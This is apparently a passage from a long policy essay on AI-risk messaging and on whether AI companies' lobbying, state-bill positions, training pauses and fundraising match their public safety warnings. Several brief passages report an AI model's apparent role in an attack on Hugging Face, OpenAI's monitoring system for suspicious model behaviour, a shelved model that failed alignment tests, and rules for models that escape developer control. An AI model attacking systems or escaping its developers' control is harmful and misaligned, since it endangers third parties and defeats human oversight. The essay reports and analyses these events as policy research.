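A long argument might have more effect than a headline. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares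 their answers from before and after.

Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

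Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from politeness towards a speaker who had spent an hour making his case, or from answering the same question twice. The audience was also very unusual, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to explain by politeness, since experts are presumably polite too, but it depends on only 25 people.

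Organisers of a popular talk could get much better evidence by giving out tickets by lottery and sending the survey to the losers as well. The losers would be a proper control group.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did randomise, and also found that experts' views hardly changed. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Some read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, each of whom has warned about advanced technology. Others read a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned on average, but chance could easily explain the change. Only 87 people reached the final questions, roughly 22 in each group. By the formula above, a difference between two groups of that size has to be about 0.6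 times s to be distinguishable from chance, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Fear works better with something to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly to find out how to stop people smoking or get them to see a doctor. In "Appealing to Fear" (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants in all. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 61% of the people who received a fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the appeals had no effect.

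The effect was about twice as large (0.43 against 0.21) when the message also included assurances that people could take the recommended action and that it would help. Fear appeals were more effective for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits people have to keep up. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the common belief that frightening people paralyses them.

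In a 1965 study, Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave Yale students pamphlets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening version made students more likely to say they would get a tetanus injection. But whether they got one depended mostly on whether the pamphlet came with a campus map and a suggestion to plan a time to visit the health centre. About 28% of the students with these instructions went, compared with 3% of those without. Some alarm was still necessary, because none of the students who got the instructions without a warning about tetanus went.

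Developers have become more specific about how to address the dangers they describe. The 2023 extinction statement warned of a threat but proposed no policy, while Amodei's second pacing essay came with an outline of a law. Research on fear appeals suggests that this should make the essay more persuasive. However, most of that research is about dangers that people can reduce on their own, for example by getting vaccinated, so it may not apply to AI. Someone frightened by a warning about superintelligence can write to a legislator or vote for a candidate, but the result depends on what millions of other people do.

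*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation by Johanna at Oxford, tested fear appeals about AI. The experiment randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read different articles about catastrophic risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the danger, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

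The frightening article increased perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three groups were too small to rank the articles reliably.

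People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter more than how frightened they were. But it is unclear which caused the other, because Johanna randomised the articles, not people's beliefs about regulation, and people who already want a law are probably more likely to think it would work. She also tested a great many outcomes without firm predictions and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

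By contrast, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. If this holds up, the tone of a warning may affect which policy people favour as well as how much they worry. A developer who wants testing but opposes a pause would then have a good reason to sound hopeful.

Frightening pictures may add little to the effect of a warning. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier American experiment in which people who read a warning that AI was dangerous and could end humanity supported AI less than people who read about social progress. Images of menacing AIs from films made no difference to support.

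### Who gives the warning

Most of the dispute about developers' warnings is about who is giving them. Sacks and Greer both distrust the executives, although they disagree about the danger. Many people would presumably listen more readily to a scientist with no shares in an AI company.

Old experiments suggest that people are more easily persuaded by a source they trust, at least for a while. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several subjects, including whether atomic submarines were practical. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Across all the subjects, articles from trusted sources changed a net total of about 23% of opinions, and the same articles from distrusted sources changed about 7%. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently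 because students remembered the argument better than its source.

A speaker with a bad reputation can also gain credibility by arguing against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with statements from an imaginary convict. When he argued that courts should be more lenient, he persuaded almost nobody. When he argued that they should be stricter, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official. An executive who asks for limits on their own company might gain credibility in the same way. But people who had heard Sacks describe the request as regulatory capture might see it as self-serving, like the convict's argument for leniency.

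Many people distrust AI developers. When Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The Future of Life Institute (2025), itself a non-profit, found that adults looking for guidance on AI safety were more inclined to trust university researchers, international bodies and non-profits, though one in five trusted nobody. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is having unintended consequences.

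In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text by a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. The one exception was in how much the positive texts changed people's desire for a refrigerator with AI, but the study measured so many outcomes that a single exception could easily be due to chance.

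We can probably learn little about executives from this result. A journalist who reports on AI's electricity use has no more to gain from the story than a scientist does, whereas Amodei's company could gain or lose billions of dollars from the rules he proposes. But another of Brodeur and colleagues' findings is relevant to distraction. People who read about AI's energy use also became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Worry about one problem seems to have spread to others, much as it did among Hoes and Gilardi's participants in February 2024.

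Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to a script as they listened. In late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about, and the script became much more persuasive. In July, participants had supported specific rules whether or not they believed in a catastrophe.

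The contrast is suggestive and fits YouGov's finding that only liberals have become more worried about extinction since 2023. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed more than the messenger. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with an argument that AI dehumanises them. Focus groups are usually small, so the August participants may also have been easier to convince.

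The closest thing to a proper test is a Chinese experiment described in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026). In April 2026, 635 adults spent 40 seconds looking at an imitation post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post was randomly attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants then reported how credible and how frightening they found the post, and how much they trusted AI and science.

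Zhang published the raw data in June with a description of the design but no findings. Each source was assigned only about 106 participants, enough to detect a large difference between a company and a scientist but not a subtle one. The listed measures do not include support for regulation, and Chinese readers may think about companies and governments quite differently from Americans.

### How to test the messenger

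A better experiment would give Americans the same warning from different people and measure what they then want the government to do. Researchers would not have to deceive anyone about the source, because both AI executives and academics signed the extinction statement of 2023, and von der Leyen quoted it in a speech. Researchers could assign participants at random to six groups:

- no warning
- the statement with no source
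- the statement from the heads of AI companies
- the statement from university scientists
- the statement from a head of government or, for von der Leyen, of the European Commission
- the statement from the heads of AI companies, with a note that they have asked for laws to restrict their own companies.

The last group would show whether an executive gains credibility by appearing to argue against their own interests, as the convict did. A seventh group, given a note describing the critics' charge of regulatory capture, would show how easily that credibility is lost.

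To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each group. The difference between messengers is likely to be small, perhaps 0.1 standard deviations, so an experiment would need about 1,570 people per group. Six groups would need 9,420, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing how liberals and conservatives respond to each messenger would take several times as many.

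Some questions should require participants to choose between priorities. Participants could decide whether a legislature should first debate a bill on catastrophic risk or one on discrimination by AI, or they could divide a small sum of real money between charities that work on each. These choices would test for distraction in a way that ratings cannot. Researchers should also repeat the survey a month later to see whether the messenger's influence fades, as it did in 1951.

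If the result showed that people respond to warnings the same way whoever gives them, Amodei would deserve no more blame for public hostility to AI than the scientists who have said similar things for years. Baker's complaint about him would be stronger if executives alarmed people more than scientists did, perhaps because people assume that a company would not exaggerate the dangers of its own product.

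## Whether the companies' conduct matches their calls

Alex Bores complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Readers can partly check this against the companies' letters to governors, papers for officials and records of donations. The complaint fits OpenAI well for much of the time since 2022. It fits Anthropic less well, with one large exception in October. It hardly applies to Meta, which has lobbied against strict rules and seldom asked for any.

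### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent European officials a paper about the EU's draft AI Act. Some legislators wanted to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have required extensive testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, though it could be used in high-risk ways. Billy Perrigo of *TIME* obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. That month the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that dropped the high-risk classification for general-purpose models but placed some lighter duties on the makers of large models.

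OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman first testified to the Senate, although critics often cite it as proof that his testimony was insincere. His own remarks are harder to excuse. On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking senators for a licensing agency, he said in London that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. The two positions are compatible, since the agency would have licensed powerful models above a threshold, while the European rules would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. But this distinction is close to the critics' complaint that companies welcome rules only on distant dangers.

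By 2025 Altman no longer wanted the agency either. On 8 May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He preferred light federal rules and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

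AI became much more capable between the two hearings, so growing fear cannot explain the change, but politics might. In 2023 Democrats ran the Senate, and many of its members wanted to regulate AI. In 2025 the committee's chairman was Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed such rules, and the new Trump administration had promised to remove them. OpenAI's call for shared limits in November 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face, but it also came just before power in Congress was due to change hands. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) noted the same timing for Amodei's essay, published the same day. Altman may have changed his mind twice for good reasons, but a company that wanted to please whoever held power would have taken the same three positions in the same order.

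### Positions on state bills

Bills are a better test than hearings, because a company has to respond to a specific text that might become law. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the strictest of the early bills. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

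OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, telling Wiener that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Musk supported it, although his company, xAI, would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers also supported it, some of them publicly disagreeing with their employers.

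Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It objected to a new state agency and to penalties before any harm had occurred, and Wiener accepted many of its changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei described his part in this in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that all the big companies hated the bill and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He said he therefore sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor. If this is accurate, Anthropic worked harder for the bill than its lukewarm letter suggested. It also removed some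 of the parts that developers had most reason to fear. In a widely read reply, one commenter asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws at all.

SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, placed much lighter demands on large developers, which already published most of what it required. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Meta lobbied against the bill.

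OpenAI also took legal action that alarmed supporters of SB 53. That August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small advocacy group campaigning for the bill. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages about the bill. The company said it was trying to learn whether Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was funding its critics. Calvin denied any such link and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

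| Company | Public request | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transparency laws, then mandatory testing and pacing | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Criticised an early version, supported the final one |
| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023, light federal rules in 2025, shared limits in 2026 | Opposed | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Supported the final version |
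| Google | Industry-funded standards body in 2026 | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | No clear position of its own |
| Meta | Few new rules; no coordinated slowdown | Opposed | Lobbied against | A trade group it co-founded opposed it |

The support for New York's RAISE Act in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because Governor Kathy Hochul made the bill much more like California's SB 53 before she signed it that December. Companies that already had to comply with SB 53 gave up little by welcoming a similar law.

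The companies also disagreed over a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times*. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

In April 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had testified for an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for many catastrophes if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The two companies disagreed again in September over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That same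 month, Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic does.

OpenAI could reply that it wants evaluators but would rather have one federal rule than many state ones. That preference is reasonable, because fifty different testing regimes would waste a lot of effort. But Congress has passed no such rule, and for most of this period OpenAI preferred to be regulated by the level of government least likely to do it.

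Anthropic's record on state bills is the best of the four companies. According to Amodei, after California's SB 53 it pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law. The claim about its influence is his own, but Anthropic's public support for these measures is not in doubt.

### Money for elections

In August 2025 a new super PAC, Leading the Future, announced that it had more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Its main backers were Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave about $25 million with his wife, Anna. The group says it wants a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Bores, who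 had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

OpenAI has said that it does not fund super PACs and that Brockman gave his own money. But fifteen months later he signed OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence. He may well want strict international limits on a few extremely powerful systems and see state laws as a nuisance. Even so, his donation paid for attacks on a legislator whose law requires little more than transparency, far less than he now proposes.

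Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group run by two former members of Congress, one from each party, that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei described this as funding a counterweight to Leading the Future. The gift was consistent with the position in Anthropic's essays, but it was a small sacrifice. On the day it announced the gift, the company also announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors, 1,500 times as much.

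*The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026, mostly to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta's political spending is more consistent with its stated views than that of OpenAI's president, so such consistency doesn't show that a company is concerned about safety.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. The draft would let it do so only with a court's permission, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured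 (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge of all this, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use.

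The preemption clause caused the most anger. It would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

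Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company has held its June position on state laws since 2024.

| | June 2026 | Leaked draft | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The government, after a failed test | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Who could evaluate models | Agencies, or firms the government authorises and inspects | Firms that register and certify themselves | Agencies, or organisations they license |
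| State safety laws | A narrow override, in return for a very strong federal law | An override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Free to go further in most areas |

On all three points, the draft was weaker than what Amodei publicly asked for before and after it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

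Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI, and an early version would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it sets standards for evaluators and makes it easier to block models. Hashim granted that Anthropic's draft was better on computer security, escaped models and automated research. Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft would cover too many companies, and safety advocates that it would do too little to regulate them. Both complaints could be right, because the draft combined a low computing threshold with weak enforcement powers.

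Anthropic had reasons to fear government power. In February, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In June, the administration temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A court hearing would protect any developer from a vindictive official, and Amodei's June essay had asked for safeguards against political favouritism. This explains the proposed role for a judge, but not why evaluators would need no licence.

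*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's reply that the draft translated Anthropic's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked for it. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and require developers to be able to shut a model down. He wanted courts to apply a meaningful test for blocking, but not one so strict that the power would never be used. Mowshowitz answered that a government facing an irreversible danger should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

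Amodei went further in his December post, writing that the text had not been a serious attempt to pass a law and that he had therefore never read it. He said that the staff should not have made it look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. In October, however, an Anthropic spokesperson had said that the bill represented the company's framework and added, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

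These accounts are hard to reconcile. Carelessness might explain the draft just as well as cunning, but a legislator who received it could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read it. If Congress had passed the draft, three state laws would have lost much of their force, whatever he intended.

Amodei was replying to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic was good at saying sensible things about legislation and should now be judged by its actions. In the post, which 凤凰网科技 translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five elements of his November outline, with federal law mainly as a minimum standard, and that this would soon be clear. The reworded preemption clause will be the first chance to check whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

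### Delays, pauses and a shelved model

Some of the companies' actions have required more sacrifice than signing a letter. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly because it feared starting a race. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took most of the market. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. By November it had postponed further releases, moved researchers from improving its models to making them safer, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

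In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be about half its lead. The delay gains the public much less time, since Lifland estimated that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

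In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise not to train models beyond certain levels of capability unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone, which is the same reasoning as in the two-company example. Without the promise, Anthropic can reverse the later delay whenever it likes.

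OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news service Yicai in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and estimated that the system would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also moved many researchers to alignment and monitoring.

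The pause was partly an admission of failure. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI already had tools to detect what its models were trying to do, but had not used them in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI's own safety framework also required some of the new precautions. The company thought that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI still deserves credit for following its own rules, especially when breaking them would be profitable, but a pause that those rules partly required is a smaller sacrifice than an unexpected one.

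The first pause also did not hold up sales for long. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman was considering a joint voluntary pause with rivals. Later that month OpenAI halted training a second time, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Withholding a finished model is more convincing than slowing an unfinished one, because the company has already paid for the finished model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

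Google's record is weaker. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised to be open about its safety tests, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish a safety report until weeks later.

### Record fundraising

Both companies kept raising money to build more powerful models while they warned and delayed. OpenAI raised more than $100 billion from private investors in early 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei's second pacing essay appeared eleven days later.

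Suppose Anthropic's next model would raise its annual revenue of $65 billion by 20%, an invented figure. The increase would be $13 billion a year, so a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion (13 × 6/52), under 2% of what the company had just raised. The cost could be much higher if a rival used those weeks to win customers permanently.

Raising money doesn't by itself contradict the warnings. Someone who believes a careful company should stay at the frontier has to pay for the chips, and Amodei has always said that Anthropic needs commercial success for its mission. But new shareholders expect a return, which will make the next delay harder to defend. Amodei also announced the delay after investors had bought their shares. Announcing it before the sale, when bad news might have lowered the price, would have been a stronger signal.

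### Two studies of industry influence

Individual cases can mislead, because critics and defenders choose different ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to get a broader view of American policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Successful lobbying therefore counts as capture only if the outcome is bad for the public, as when a company weakens a good law.

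In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees saw a list of ways that industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered most for AI.

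| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. One example was the EU AI Act, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Fewer experts shared Stigler's worry about strict rules that keep out competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

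The study collected opinions, and the experts could not observe private lobbying any better than other outsiders. The researchers found some interviewees through acquaintances, and 17 interviews are too few to say how common these opinions are. The experts suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not agree on which outcomes harm the public. The interviews predate SB 1047, Leading the Future and the calls of 2026. The high score for agenda-setting still supports part of the critics' case, since warnings of extinction are one way to influence what legislators discuss.

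Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, from lobbying to hiring former officials. They checked the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles. The two most common categories were trying to shape public discussion and knowledge, and breaking laws or interpreting them contentiously, on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires AI companies to be free.

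All three are arguments against rules. If AI companies mostly captured regulators by asking for regulation, as Sacks and Andreessen suggest, one would expect safety or catastrophe near the top of the list. The finding fits the interviews and the behaviour of most companies in the table of state bills. It also suggests that supporting a strict bill is more unusual, which makes a company that does so a little more believable.

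The study does not refute Sacks, though. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Reporters are more likely to cover a noisy campaign against a law than a quiet suggestion about its wording. The study counts how often an argument appears, not how well it works, so a rare method could still be the most effective. It also covers companies such as Amazon and Apple, which have made no comparable warnings, so an industry-wide average is weak evidence about Anthropic.

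The two kinds of capture can also occur in a single text. Anthropic's draft asked for federal regulation but would have removed stronger powers from the states, so if it had passed, some developers would have faced fewer rules. Legislators who sort companies into those for and against regulation would miss this unless they read the preemption clause.

### Why conduct does not reveal motive

OpenAI's August pause has at least four plausible explanations. Its leaders may have feared what the next model would do. They may have wanted to avoid the lawsuits and embarrassment of another incident like the one at Hugging Face. A training run may have been going badly, as some Chinese internet users suspected when they asked whether safety would become the standard excuse for disappointing results. Or OpenAI may have given up little by pausing, since it could have used the idle training chips to serve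 customers. It was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI's finances don't show what its motive was. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. One can argue that a company so far behind would pause only if it were truly worried, or equally that it badly needed a respectable reason for being behind. All four explanations fit the announcement, and several could be true at once.

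A position on a bill is just as ambiguous a sign of whether someone fears AI. Someone terrified of AI might have opposed SB 1047 because they thought a state law would delay a better federal one, and SB 53 might have drawn support from people without that fear because they had nothing to lose by backing it and it looked responsible.

People at the same company can also contradict one another without anyone having planned it. Altman can ask for limits while Brockman funds opponents of state laws and a lobbyist in Boston works against mandatory evaluators. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A delay may happen because these employees won an argument, in which case it is little evidence of what the chief executive believes.

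A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives when different motives would lead to different acts. A company that delays a model out of fear would probably keep delaying after a rival releases a better one, whereas a company that delays for good publicity would probably release its own. A sincere company would also probably support clauses in proposed laws that burden it more than its competitors, and sometimes act cautiously when nobody is watching. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the best example of such caution, because few people had heard of the company and it had little publicity to gain. But Anthropic was also young and short of computing power, so it may have had other reasons to wait.

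Internal documents like Philip Morris's would be better evidence, but outsiders have none about the companies' decisions in 2026. Legislators can still add licences for evaluators to Anthropic's draft without knowing why the company left them out.

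## What governments did after the calls

If developers' warnings had caused a panic, governments would probably have passed rules in a hurry, some of them going well beyond the danger. If the calls were successful regulatory capture, the rules that followed would probably have suited the companies that called for them. Two older laws show roughly how fast an alarmed Congress can move. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt.

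### After the warnings of 2023

In July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, seven AI companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. On 30 October, Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but they could still release any model they liked. Most of the order directed federal agencies to address immediate harms, such as discrimination and fraud, as well as catastrophic risk.

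Two days later, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they agreed on no binding rules. Several companies said they would let governments test their models before release, and Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes to do the testing. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said the week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

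Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in an outline for a law that September, but Congress never voted on it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the main American response to the warnings of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. The administration also turned the US safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which puts more emphasis on promoting AI, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*.

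European legislators moved slowly too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have prompted it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

### Attempts to block state laws in 2025

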